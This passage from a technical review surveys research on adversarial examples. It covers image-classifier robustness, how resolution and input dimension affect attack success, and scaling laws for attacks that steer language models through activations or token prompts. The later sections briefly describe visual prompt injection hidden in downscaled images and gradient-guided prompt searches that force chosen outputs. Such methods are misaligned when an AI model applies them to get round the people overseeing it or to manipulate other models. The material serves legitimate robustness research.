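| All seeds | 0.43 | 0.90 | 1.35 | 2.31 |
| One class of food | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 |
| All food | 0.65 | 0.96 | 1.26 | 1.86 |
| One image generator | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 |
| All image generators | 1.17 | 1.53 | 1.87 | 2.46 |

For a class of seeds, the typical side of the box shrinks from 0.45 at 32×32 pixels to 0.054 at 96×96. At 96×96, the box has a volume of about 10⁻³⁴⁹⁰⁰, compared with 1 for the cube of all possible images.

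If the whole class lies inside the box, its peak density U is at least exp(λn). The cube theorem then gives no guarantee for large n unless the mean squared error per value exceeds about λ/π. For the seeds, that threshold is 0.25 at 32×32 and 0.93 at 96×96. Two images of random noise have a mean squared difference of 0.17, so an attacker allowed that much error at either size could replace the picture entirely.

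Real attacks succeed with errors thousands of times smaller. Most of the networks that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attacked failed on 90% of images at errors of 10⁻⁴ or less, and the most robust one failed at 6.7 × 10⁻⁴. For the theorem to apply to an error of 10⁻⁴ at these image sizes, λ would have to be below 0.001, so a class would have to fill a box with typical sides longer than 0.999.

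### How reliable the boxes are

The values of λ depend heavily on how the images were prepared. The seed dataset has only 300 photographs per class. A box around 300 images has width in only 299 directions, so its volume is zero and λ is infinite. To avoid this, the researchers made 100 altered copies of each photograph by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing it, which gave them 30,000 images per class, slightly more than the 27,648 values in a 96×96 image.

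Most of the box's directions therefore have width only because of the alterations. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues describe the copies as a numerical device, not a faithful sample of the class. A different set of alterations could give different exponents, and perhaps a different rate of increase with image size.

The box is also not guaranteed to contain any image that wasn't used to draw it. Given 30,000 independent images, a new one has about a 1 in 15,000 chance of falling outside their range in any particular direction. On average, it would fall outside the range in nearly two of the 27,648 directions, so most new images could be at least slightly outside the box. But much of the box may be empty, in which case the class is more localised than λ suggests.

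These problems make λ uncertain, but they are unlikely to bring the cube theorem's threshold down to the size of a typical attack. Doubling every side of the box lowers λ by 0.69. For the seeds at 32×32, that reduces the threshold from 0.25 to 0.03, which is still hundreds of times larger than a typical attack.

The measurements are weaker evidence that a robust classifier exists. Under Pal and colleagues' theorem, robustness requires localisation, but the classes must also be far enough apart. At 96×96, the box around all the seeds has a λ of 2.31, compared with 2.91 for a single class. Most of the localisation is therefore common to the whole dataset and does not separate one kind of seed from another. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider the separation generally intractable to measure directly.

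### The inputs a network accepts with confidence

If the data do not make adversarial examples inevitable, the networks may be the cause. Salvatore and colleagues argue that networks confidently accept far too many inputs. For each class, they study the set of all inputs that a network assigns to that class with a probability above 0.9. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold; a simpler name is "class region".

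To sample a class region, they start with an image of random noise and repeatedly change it in the direction that raises the class's probability, keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. They stop once the probability passes 0.9. They then use two methods to estimate the region's dimension from up to a million such samples.

The *participation ratio* measures how evenly the samples vary across directions. If v₁, …, vₙ are the variances along the principal components, the ratio is

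(v₁ + … + vₙ)² / (v₁² + … + vₙ²).

It equals k if k directions have the same variance and the others have none. A few directions with very large variances make it small, even if the samples also vary a little in many others.

The *two-nearest-neighbour* method estimates intrinsic dimension by comparing each sample's distances to its closest and second-closest neighbours. If the intrinsic dimension is d, the second distance is more than r times the first for a fraction r^(−d) of samples. In 20 dimensions, the second neighbour is over 10% further away than the first for about 15% of samples, while in 500 dimensions this almost never happens. Like other neighbour-based methods, it underestimates high dimensions, and the estimates for class regions were still rising at a million samples.

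The results for CIFAR-10, where n is 3,072, were approximately:

| Images | Participation ratio | Two-nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images of one class | 10 | 20 |
| Class region of an ordinary network | 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Class region of the most robust networks | 250 | at least 150 |

The participation ratio was over 130,000 out of 150,528 for an ordinary ImageNet network, compared with about 20 for natural images of one class. Because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks and people are "exponentially misaligned".

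The participation ratios of ordinary networks are almost exactly what random noise would give. In a finite sample, even noise that varies equally in every direction has a participation ratio below n. A million noise images would give about 3,063 at CIFAR-10's size and about 131,000 at ImageNet's. The search starts from noise and has to change it very little before an ordinary network becomes confident, so the samples keep the statistics of noise. The figure of 3,060 is therefore good evidence that the class region comes close to almost every noise image, but much weaker evidence about the region's shape elsewhere.

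CLIP, the model that matches images with descriptions, gave a similar result. Its regions had participation ratios above 135,000 for meaningful descriptions such as "a photo of a bedroom", and a statistically indistinguishable ratio for a string of random letters. The samples for both kinds of text looked like noise.

### Random slices through input space

In an earlier paper, *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) measured the dimension of class regions without relying on the statistics of noise. They searched for an input of the target class by starting from a training image of another class and moving only in a chosen number of random directions. The more directions the search needs, the lower the dimension of the class region. This is because two flat surfaces in n-dimensional space usually meet if their dimensions add up to at least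 n. In three-dimensional space, for example, a random line usually hits a plane but misses another line.

For a CIFAR-10 network with over 90% accuracy, every class region had an estimated dimension above 3,000. Moving along fewer than 72 random directions in the 3,072-dimensional input space was therefore typically enough to reach 50% probability for any chosen class.

This confirms that class regions are very extensive, but it does not show that they are close to the starting image, because the search could move any distance along the chosen directions. The estimated dimension also depends on how wide the region appears from the starting image, so a nearby region gets a higher estimate than a distant one of the same size and shape.

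### How dimension could bring a region closer

Salvatore and colleagues use an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, to explain how a high dimension could cause adversarial examples. The ellipsoid has d dimensions and a random centre in the n-dimensional cube. The expected squared distance from a random point in the cube to the ellipsoid is approximately

(n − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term comes from the n − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no width. In each, the average squared difference between two random points is 1/6, and the ellipsoid can do nothing to reduce it. The second term comes from the other d directions, where a gap remains only if the point lies beyond the ellipsoid's surface.

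For n = 3,072, an ellipsoid with 250 dimensions leaves a squared distance of at least 470, or a length of about 22. With 3,060 dimensions, the first term is only 2, or a length of 1.4. The usual budget of 8/255 allows a length of up to 1.74, so the change in this term alone takes an attack from hopeless to easy.

The second term matters too. In simulations with radii between 6 and 30, chosen to roughly match the estimated volume of an ordinary network's class region, the squared distance fell from about 500 for low dimensions to about 50 for the full 3,072. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, four times the usual limit on perturbations. In this model, a higher dimension therefore brings a region closer, but not close enough to explain real attacks.

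### Eighteen networks and the question of cause

Salvatore and colleagues tested the idea on 18 CIFAR-10 classifiers from RobustBench. More robust networks had class regions that were lower in dimension and further from random noise, though the decline in dimension was uneven. One network with 43% robust accuracy still had participation ratios from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, and all its samples looked like noise. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, the regions for horses, dogs and deer had ratios of 140, 133 and 80, and their samples were recognisable as those animals. ImageNet networks showed the same overall trend.

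This is a correlation among networks that also differ in design, training method and training data. Adversarial training could produce both robustness and low-dimensional samples without one causing the other. None of the 18 networks was trained specifically to have low-dimensional class regions, so the comparison cannot show whether reducing the dimension would improve robustness.

The fixed threshold of 0.9 may exaggerate the trend. Ordinary networks often give the correct class a probability of 95% or more, but robust networks typically give it only 60–70%, even on test images they classify correctly. A robust network's class region at 0.9 therefore excludes many normal photographs. Lowering a network's confidence everywhere would shrink this region without moving the boundaries between its labels or changing its robust accuracy.

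The sampling method links the measured dimension to distance, so the two measurements are not independent tests of the theory. If a network becomes confident after a tiny change, the samples stay close to the starting noise and their participation ratio is almost n. The ratio can fall when the search moves further from the noise, because the search can then give the samples common patterns. For some of the more robust networks, the search needed added noise or momentum, and it failed for one class in each of two networks, including the RobustBench leader.

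Salvatore and colleagues partly addressed the choice of starting point by repeating the distance measurements from natural images. The distances were slightly shorter but closely tracked those from noise. For the lowest-dimensional regions, the squared distance from noise was about 600, which is a distance of about 24. This is only an upper limit on the shortest distance, but it is far larger than the changes that still fool the most robust networks. Those changes only have to cross the nearest boundary between labels, whereas this search has to make the network 90% confident in a particular class.

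The comparison with people has a similar weakness. Someone who recognises a photograph of a dog will still recognise it after a faint change in any of the 3,072 directions, so the set of images that people accept as dogs extends in every direction. The estimates of 10 and 20 dimensions describe the photographs in a dataset, not everything that people would recognise. A robust network also has to accept small changes in every direction, so its class regions cannot be 20-dimensional. It needs to keep those regions away from images of other classes.

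Fort and colleagues found that more accurate networks, and those more robust to corrupted images, had *higher*-dimensional class regions. Robustness to corruption is different from robustness to an attacker, and the two studies measure dimension differently, so their results can both be right. Together they suggest that dimension alone is a poor predictor of robustness. A direct test would train otherwise similar networks to have class regions of different dimensions, then compare their robust accuracy under the same attacks.

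## Experiments that change image resolution

The measurements of image data do not show whether larger images are easier to attack in practice. Researchers can test this directly by taking the same pictures at several sizes, training a network at each size, and attacking each one. Some researchers have enlarged small images by copying pixels, while others have shrunk large photographs. The two approaches give different results.

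### Copied pixels

Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits from 28×28 pixels to 56×56 and 112×112 by turning each pixel into a b×b block of identical pixels. Their proof that the ℓ2 change needed to defeat every classifier then grows by a factor of b converts classifiers for one size into classifiers for the other:

1. Any large-image classifier can label a small image by first copying its pixels. A change of length ε to the small image becomes a change of length bε to the large one. If changes of length ε defeat every small-image classifier, changes of length bε therefore defeat every large-image classifier.
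2. Any small-image classifier can label a large image by first averaging each block. Averaging reduces the length of a change by a factor of at least b. If changes of length bε defeat every large-image classifier, changes of length ε therefore defeat every small-image classifier.

Networks with ordinary training fell well short of the predicted pattern. At the same ℓ2 length, attacks succeeded far more often on the larger digits, even though that length allows less change per value in a larger image. Networks with adversarial training followed the prediction. The attacker needed twice the length at 56×56 as at 28×28, and twice as much again at 112×112, so the change per value stayed the same. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found a similar contrast between ordinary and adversarial training on enlarged CIFAR-10 images.

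The adversarially trained networks also switched abruptly from robust to vulnerable as the perturbation budget grew, as the cube theorem predicts. Shafahi and colleagues suspect that these networks were nearly as robust as any classifier can be. The doubling is weak evidence for this, because any network that averages the copied pixels will show it, however fragile the network is. Mahloujifar and colleagues' measurements count against the suspicion, because concentration of measure accounted for only a small part of the errors a leading MNIST network made under ℓ2 attacks.

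Another comparison used different kinds of images with almost the same number of values. A 56×56 MNIST digit has 3,136 values and a CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072, and both datasets have ten classes. The CIFAR-10 network was far easier to attack, with or without adversarial training. Input dimension therefore cannot be the main reason CIFAR-10 is harder to defend than MNIST. Shafahi and colleagues attribute the difference to the photographs' greater complexity, which spreads each class more widely and lowers its peak density U. But they did not measure U, and the distance between classes could also explain the result. Yang and colleagues found that the closest MNIST images with different labels were more than three times as far apart as those in CIFAR-10.

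### Photographs at four resolutions

Copying pixels enlarges an image without adding detail. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues instead shrank the high-resolution originals of their seed, food and image-generator datasets to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side. The number of values per image, n, rises from 12,288 to 480,000, a factor of 39.

They used four architectures. Three were convolutional networks (MobileNet, EfficientNet and ResNet-50), which they pre-trained on ImageNet and then trained further on each dataset. The fourth was CLIP's image encoder, left unchanged, with a small trainable classifier on top. Each architecture had four versions: one without a defence, one that compressed images as JPEGs before classifying them, one that removed noise from images, and one with adversarial training. With three datasets and four image sizes, this made 192 networks, each trained and tested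 at a single size.

The attack followed the gradient in small steps until the network made a mistake, with settings tuned to keep the change as small as possible. The main measure is the mean squared error per value that was enough to fool a network on 90% of the test images it had originally classified correctly. The table gives this threshold in millionths. Changing every value by one brightness level produces an error of about 15 millionths.

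| Images and network | 64 | 128 | 256 | 400 | Fall in threshold | ℓ2 length at 64 and 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, ordinary MobileNet | 12.5 | 3.01 | 0.945 | 0.449 | 28-fold | 0.39, 0.46 |
| Food, ordinary ResNet-50 | 13.5 | 4.86 | 2.08 | 1.72 | 8-fold | 0.41, 0.91 |
| Food, adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 316 | 149 | 86.5 | 56.8 | 6-fold | 1.97, 5.22 |
| Seeds, most robust network at each size | 667 | 100 | 73.6 | 43.2 | 15-fold | 2.86, 4.55 |
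| Generators, ordinary ResNet-50 | 6.93 | 1.92 | 0.082 | 0.053 | 132-fold | 0.29, 0.16 |
| Generators, adversarially trained MobileNet | 71.1 | 37.5 | 5.01 | 0.208 | 342-fold | 0.93, 0.32 |
| Generators, most robust network at each size | 71.1 | 37.5 | 6.48 | 3.08 | 23-fold | 0.93, 1.22 |

For the most robust network at each size, the threshold fell about 6-fold on food, 15-fold on seeds and over 20-fold on generators. Some of these comparisons are between different architectures. On seeds, the most robust network was an EfficientNet at 64 pixels and a ResNet-50 at the other sizes. Most of the fall on seeds came between 64 and 128 pixels. From 128 to 400 pixels, the threshold fell by only about half, while n rose almost tenfold.

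In these results, whether larger images are easier to attack depends on how the change is measured. If the attacker needed the same ℓ2 length at every size, the threshold would fall 39-fold, matching the rise in n. On food, it fell by between 5-fold and 28-fold for all 16 combinations of architecture and defence. The attacker therefore needed a larger ℓ2 change at 400 pixels than at 64, but a smaller average change per pixel. On the generator images, the threshold fell more than 39-fold for seven of the eight combinations that used MobileNet or ResNet-50, so those seven became easier to fool by either measure.

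### Choosing the wrong label at each size

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also tested how much more an attacker must change an image to get a particular wrong label than to get any wrong label. On food images, the mean squared error for a targeted attack, averaged over target labels, was 3.6 times the untargeted error at 64 pixels and 2.6 times at 400. On seed images, the ratio fell from 3.8 to 2.3. For the hardest target label, it fell from 5.5 to 4.4 on food and from 6.3 to 3.2 on seeds. Because these ratios compare squared errors, a ratio of 2.6 means the change is about 1.6 times as long.

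The generator images did not follow this trend. Their average ratio fell from 3.5 at 64 pixels to 2.3 at 128, then rose to 3.9 at 400. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attribute the rise to numerical fluctuations, because the changes at that size were extremely small.

These results only partly support the theorem that forcing a particular label lengthens the required perturbation by at most a fixed amount. The extra length rose from about 1.7 to 3.2 on food and from 0.8 to 1.2 on the generator images, but fell from 2.7 to 2.3 on seeds. Still, choosing the label never made an attack impractical for any pair of classes.

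### Why real detail gives a different result

Adversarial training kept the required change per value constant on enlarged digits but not on shrunken photographs. One difference is that a larger photograph contains detail that the smaller version lacks, and networks may come to rely on that detail. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that the effect is strongest on the generator images because telling generators apart depends on weak cues, similar to the weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' artificial dataset.

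The falling thresholds describe what these networks learned, however, and are not a limit that resolution imposes on all classifiers. A classifier for 256×256 photographs could average each 4×4 block and pass the result to a network for 64×64 images. Averaging never increases the mean squared error of a change, so the combination is at least as robust per value as the small network. On food, the best network at 64 pixels had a threshold of about 315 millionths and the best at 256 had 86.5 millionths, so shrinking the photographs first should beat every network trained at 256 pixels on this measure. The small network might need retraining, because the study shrank its images by interpolation instead of averaging. It would also usually be less accurate on unaltered photographs.

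The strength of adversarial training may also have varied with image size. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained with an attack that stopped at the network's first mistake instead of using a fixed budget, so a network that could be fooled by tiny changes was trained mainly on tiny changes. The attack could take at most 200 steps of size 0.01. If that size is the ℓ2 length of a step, as is usual for this kind of attack, no training change could be longer than 2, which allows 4.6 brightness levels per value at 64 pixels but only 0.7 at 400. For MobileNet on the generator images, adversarial training raised the threshold more than 9-fold at 64 pixels but less than 3-fold at 400.

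### Other problems with the comparison

CLIP always resizes its input to 224×224 pixels, so in its experiments the attacker's image changed size but the network's input did not. Its threshold on food images still fell more than 6-fold, which means a larger network input cannot be the whole explanation.

The set of test images also changes with resolution, because the threshold is calculated only from images that a network first classified correctly, and networks were usually more accurate at higher resolution. The set at 400 pixels therefore includes difficult images that the 64-pixel networks misclassified, and these may be easier to attack. When Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues counted all test images, networks at higher resolution could still be more accurate under the smallest changes to the images, but this advantage disappeared as the changes grew.

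Every threshold comes from a single attack method, so it is only an upper limit on the smallest successful change. Another attack might find smaller changes, and the reduction might vary with image size. The seed results also come from a test set of only about 450 images.

Mean squared error is a rough guide to what people can see, since faint grain across an image can have the same error as a bright patch in one corner. The smallest changes are too small for an ordinary image file to store, because it records brightness in whole levels. The threshold for the ordinary ResNet-50 on generator images at 400 pixels corresponds to changing every value by about a seventeenth of a level. An attacker limited to whole levels could change only about one value in 290 by one level for the same error. The decreases among the smallest thresholds are therefore better evidence about the network's sensitivity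 than about attacks on saved images.

### Changing the size after training

Robust networks can even benefit from larger images. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, adversarially trained networks on 224×224 photographs and then tested them at other sizes without retraining. All the networks they tested were most robust at 256 or 288 pixels. These are the accuracies of one of their best networks, in percent:

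| ℓ∞ budget | 192 | 224 | 256 | 288 | 320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 74.1 | 75.9 | 76.9 | 77.7 | 77.2 |
| 4/255 | 53.0 | 56.1 | 57.3 | 57.2 | 56.6 |
| 8/255 | 29.5 | 30.4 | 31.0 | 29.8 | 27.9 |

This result surprised Singh and colleagues, because a fixed ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker change more values in a larger image. At 4/255, the gain in ordinary accuracy roughly made up for this. The network kept about 74% of its correct answers under attack at 224 pixels and 73% at 320. At 8/255, that share fell from 40% to 36%, so the attacker's advantage appears at larger budgets. Higher resolution brought only marginal gains against ℓ2 attacks with a constant budget per value. Because n rises less than 3-fold across the table, this result does not rule out a larger effect over the other study's 39-fold range.

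Attackers without access to a model's weights also succeed more often on larger images. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a comparison of black-box attacks, found that untargeted ℓ∞ attacks failed more often on ImageNet photographs with fewer pixels. Shrinking the photographs also made the networks less accurate, so for attacks transferred from another model the benchmark counted only the errors that the attacks added. It suggests that an attacker with fewer directions to choose from has to move an image further to reach the decision boundary.

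Fort (2023), in *Multi-attacks*, varied the resolution of an attack while keeping the network's input resolution fixed. He looked for a single change that would give each of 1,024 CIFAR-10 images its own chosen label. He resized the images to the attack's resolution, added the change, and then resized the result to 224×224 for an ImageNet network. At higher attack resolutions, one change could fool more images at once, with a smaller ℓ∞ distance and about the same ℓ2 length. At 224×224, it could fool all the images in a batch of about 160. The advantage came from the attacker's finer control, not from a higher input dimension.

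Some attacks depend on low resolution. In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (2026), images contained hidden content that a model could read only after the image was shrunk. These attacks succeeded less often as the shrunken size increased from 64 to 336 pixels a side.

### Attacks on part of the input

Another way to study dimension is to keep the image and network the same and limit which directions the attacker can use. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, let the attacker change only d randomly chosen values out of n. For an ℓp budget ε with p above 1, the success rate depended almost entirely on

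ε · (d/n)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The power is 1 for ℓ∞ attacks and ½ for ℓ2 attacks. The curves for different values of d nearly coincided after this rescaling, for networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. To keep the same success rate, an attacker with partial control needs a larger budget:

| Share of values the attacker controls | ℓ∞ budget | ℓ2 budget |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 1.4 times |
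| 10% | 10 times | 3.2 times |
| 1% | 100 times | 10 times |

A linear classifier follows the same rule. An ℓ∞ attack shifts its score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights on the input values the attacker can change, so limiting the attacker to a random tenth of the values cuts the shift to about a tenth. An ℓ2 attack shifts the score by ε times the Euclidean length of those weights. A random tenth of the values has about a tenth of the squared length, so the shift falls only by a factor of about √10.

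The success rate dropped sharply only when the attacker controlled less than about 10% of the values. This fits the formula if the budget is much larger than an unrestricted attack would need. Hiding or protecting half of an image's values would then barely help the defender.

Godfrey and colleagues take the close fit as support for the idea that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly near each input. By contrast, the ℓ2 guarantee in the cube theorem of Shafahi and colleagues does not depend on dimension. The results need not conflict, because the theorem gives a lower bound on how often adversarial examples exist, not an estimate of how often attacks succeed.

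The formula does not predict what happens when resolution changes, because an attacker who controls the whole image has d/n = 1 at every size. The budget then depends on how the network's gradients change with n. Godfrey and colleagues suggest that restricting an attack to d directions is effectively the same as attacking a model with only d inputs. For a linear classifier, this holds if the typical weight size stays the same as inputs are added, but in standard networks before training, the input weights shrink as 1/√n.

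The experiments also used random directions, but an attacker can choose better ones. *Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack* (2020) restricted a white-box attack to smooth, low-frequency patterns. The restricted attack still succeeded on all 100 ImageNet photographs tested, and its changes were shorter on average in ℓ2 norm than those of the unrestricted attack. Removing directions cannot shorten the shortest successful change, so the restriction must have helped the attack find shorter changes.

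*Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) compared two ways of choosing the directions for a black-box attack to search. Restricting the attack to 9,024 principal components worked about as well as the basic attack, while restricting it to patterns learned from gradients worked much better. *CIVA* (2026) attacks agents that choose their actions from video frames of 12,288 values each. It first uses the agent's gradients to attack recorded frames, then restricts later attacks to the few directions that account for most of the changes made to those frames.

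## Experiments on language models: controlling activations and controlling tokens

According to the dimension-mismatch hypothesis, image classifiers are easy to attack because the attacker controls far more input dimensions than it takes to choose a label. The hypothesis is hard to test on images because the set of labels is fixed. With a language model, researchers can vary both the number of input dimensions the attacker controls and the number of possible outputs. A vocabulary of V tokens allows Vᵗ continuations of t tokens, so longer continuations enlarge the output space. Fort (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens*, used this flexibility to compare continuous and discrete attacks on the same model.

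### Dictating text through activations

In each trial, Fort drew a random context and a random target of t tokens. The model turned each context token into a vector of d numbers, and the attacker could add anything to the vectors at the first a positions. A gradient-based optimiser adjusted these additions for 300 steps to make the model continue the context with the target. Fort then measured the share of target tokens that the model ranked first. This share decreased as the target grew longer, and Fort recorded the length at which it fell below 50%.

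This length rose roughly in proportion to the number of positions the attacker controlled:

t = κa,

where κ is the *attack multiplier*. For Pythia-1.4B, one position was enough for a target of 124 tokens and eight positions for 910. Fort also tried letting the attacker change only a random fraction f of each vector, and requiring the same change to produce n different targets after n different contexts. Both reduced the length about as expected, giving t = κfa/n. Distance mattered less. In the smallest Pythia model, κ stayed at about 24 with up to 100 random tokens between the attacked position and the target, and was still 8 with 2,000.

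*Attack resistance*, χ, is the number of input bits the attacker controls for each output bit they determine. If each activation value has p bits, one position holds dp bits, and each output token takes log₂ V bits to specify, so

χ = dp / (κ · log₂ V).

Pythia-70M has 512 dimensions of 16 bits each, or 8,192 bits per position. Its vocabulary of 50,304 makes a token worth 15.6 bits. With κ = 24.2, one position determines 24.2 × 15.6 = 378 bits, and χ is 8,192/378, or 21.7. These are the results for all eight models:

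| Model | Dimensions per position (d) | Attack multiplier κ | Attack resistance χ |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | 768 | 27.2 | 28.9 |
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 24.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 36.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70.1 | 15.0 |
| Phi-1 (1.3B) | 2,048 | 42.8 | 49.0 |
| Phi-1.5 (1.3B) | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.8 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.3 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 104.9 | 25.0 |

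If χ were the same for every model, κ would be proportional to d. The Pythia models follow this pattern loosely, with χ between 15 and 25, although the largest has a lower κ than the second largest. The two Phi models have the same size and the same d, but their values of κ differ by a factor of almost two, so training matters as well as dimension.

Some limit of this kind is unavoidable because an attacker with B bits of choice can produce at most 2ᴮ different outputs. That is a tiny fraction of all possible continuations once t · log₂ V is well above B, so χ cannot fall much below 1 for random targets. This counting argument doesn't explain why χ is closer to 20.

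### Replacing tokens in the same model

For the discrete attack, Fort let the attacker replace the first tokens of a 40-token context in Pythia-70M. A greedy search tried every token in the vocabulary at the first position, kept the best, and moved on to the next position. Reaching the 50% mark took 11.7 replaced tokens for a one-token target, 16.7 for two tokens and 33.4 for four. Fort averaged these results into a multiplier of 0.12, which means the attacker needs about eight input tokens to control one output token, whereas the activations at a single position can control about 24 output tokens.

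A token gives the attacker 15.6 bits, compared with 8,192 for activations. If both attacks faced the same resistance, the token multiplier would be about 0.002 times the activation multiplier (15.6/8,192). The measured multipliers are 0.12 for tokens and 24.2 for activations, a ratio of 0.005. The corresponding resistances are 8.3 and 21.7. Fort considers this a close match for such a simple theory and concludes that a bit of input gives the attacker similar control through either route. Tokens would then give less control mainly because they carry so few bits.

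The average of 0.12 gives the most weight to the least precise of the three measurements. The standard weighting, which favours precise measurements, gives about 0.09, or 11 input tokens per output token. That ratio is twice the prediction, rather than 2.6 times. Both averages come from one small model and targets of at most four tokens, and a better search might find shorter prompts.

The two attacks also need different amounts of computation, which the bit count doesn't measure. This greedy method takes about 600,000 runs of the model to replace 12 tokens, and it produces one chosen output token about half the time. The activation attack takes 300 gradient steps.

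### What the bit count assumes

The theory's count of 16 bits per activation value is an assumption. The last few binary digits of an activation probably have little effect on the output, and Fort acknowledges that the model may not use all 16. Every experiment used the same precision, so none tested how many bits matter. If only about six do, activations and tokens have equal resistance. If only two do, activations have a resistance of 2.7, well below that of tokens. A match within a factor of 2.6 is weak support for the theory. The experiments with a fraction f of each vector are better evidence, but they only support counting dimensions and don't show that bits are the right unit.

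The scoring is also lenient. At the recorded length, the model gets only half the target tokens right on average. Fort also supplied the correct earlier tokens when testing each later one, whereas in free generation one mistake can lead to errors in all the tokens after it.

The most important limitation of these experiments for the study of adversarial examples is that they did not limit the size of the changes. In one demonstration, Fort altered 25 of the 1,024 numbers in the vector for the word "A", some by more than 5, and the model then completed "1 + 2 =" with "turtle". Altering all 1,024 made the model output a 40-token poem. An attacker who may add anything to a vector can replace it with any other vector, so κ measures how much text a freely chosen vector can control, not how small a harmful change can be.

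Anyone can change a classifier's answer by swapping in a different picture, so the puzzle with images is why such small changes are enough. A mismatch between input and output dimensions does not explain this. For the two concentric spheres described earlier, a classifier turns 500 numbers into a single bit, yet if it uses a simple threshold on distance from the origin, no change shorter than 0.15 alters its answer.

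### Longer texts from one vector

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) in effect ran an independent replication in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*. They placed one trainable vector before a text and optimised it for up to 5,000 steps. The goal was for the model to predict at least 99% of the text's tokens correctly, given the vector and the correct earlier tokens. Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce 1,568 tokens of a book this way, or 792 tokens of random words. The longest runs took 10 to 20 minutes on one GPU.

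Their results support the linear law. One vector held 512 tokens for Llama-3.2-1B, and 16 vectors held 7,168, 14 times as many. They also support measuring the output in bits. Book text is partly predictable, so each token takes fewer bits, but the total reduction in Llama-3.1-8B's uncertainty was similar for books (about 4,900 bits) and random words (about 4,500 bits).

A constant resistance does not fit these results. The last column below divides the 16-bit size of the vector by the number of bits it determined in random words:

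| Model | Dimensions | Bits determined | Input bits per output bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 501 | 25 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 630 | 26 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 1,108 | 30 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 1,026 | 40 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 2,265 | 14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 4,541 | 14 |

Pythia-1.4B and Llama-3.2-1B have vectors of the same size, but a vector controls twice as many bits in the Llama model. Pythia-2.8B again does no better than its smaller sibling. (Fort's resistances for the Pythia models are lower partly because he counts every token of a target that the model gets only half right.)

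Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Cramming*, found that a model with 99% token accuracy can still fail when it generates text freely. The remaining errors tend to fall on the first or second token. In one test, Llama-3.1-8B got 99.1% of tokens right when it was given the correct earlier ones, but only 0.4% when it had to generate the text alone. Their method adds target tokens one at a time and moves on only when the whole text so far is perfect. It achieved exact control over an average of 430 tokens of book text in Pythia-1.4B and 1,438 in Llama-3.1-8B, so long-range control does not depend on lenient scoring. Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring the Hidden Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, obtained accurate multi-token text in a single pass, where the model sees no earlier target tokens.

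Tarasov and colleagues also varied the network while keeping the vector the same size. They cut Qwen3-8B down to its first few layers and briefly retrained them. One vector then controlled 119 tokens with one layer, 304 with four and 625 with eight, compared with 774 in the full model. Input dimension limits how many tokens a vector could control, but how close an attacker can get to that limit depends on the layers above.

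All these capacities are lower bounds, because a better optimiser may reach higher ones. For SmolLM2-1.7B, parameterising the search differently raised the average from 335 tokens to 957.

*On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) proves that for a common type of transformer, every output can be produced by some continuous input. Each block in these networks computes x + f(LN(x)), where LN rescales the vector x to a standard size. The term f(LN(x)) therefore stays bounded however large x is, and a continuous function that adds a bounded term to x reaches every point. The theorem doesn't limit the size of the input or give a way to find it, and it doesn't carry over to tokens.

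### What short prompts can reach

*What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) measured how often a prompt of up to ten tokens, placed before a passage from Wikipedia, could make a model produce a chosen next token. The search found such a prompt at least 97% of the time when the target was the token that came next in the passage. When targets were drawn evenly from the most to the least likely tokens, it found one 46% of the time on Falcon-7b. A 46% success rate with up to ten tokens is close to Fort's figure of 50% with 11.7 tokens, even though Falcon-7b is about 100 times larger than Fort's model and the search method was different.

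Among the tokens the searches reached, the least likely ones needed prompts about as long as the more likely ones, although a theory based on bits would predict longer prompts for less likely tokens. The searches give only a lower limit on what is reachable, so a better search might reach some of the 54% that failed.

Bhargava and colleagues also prove a limit for a single attention layer of a transformer. An attacker who controls k input vectors of bounded norm cannot produce some outputs, and the bound loosens in proportion to k. Unlike Fort's law, this result includes a limit on the size of the input vectors, but it does not cover a whole model.

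For longer targets, *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues, 2024) used GCG, the gradient-guided token search, to look for the shortest prompt that makes a model output a given string. For 100 random strings of 3 to 17 tokens, the search never found a prompt shorter than the string, as the counting argument would suggest. But Pythia-1.4B could produce almost half of the famous quotations tested from prompts shorter than the quotation, because the model had already stored the text in its weights.

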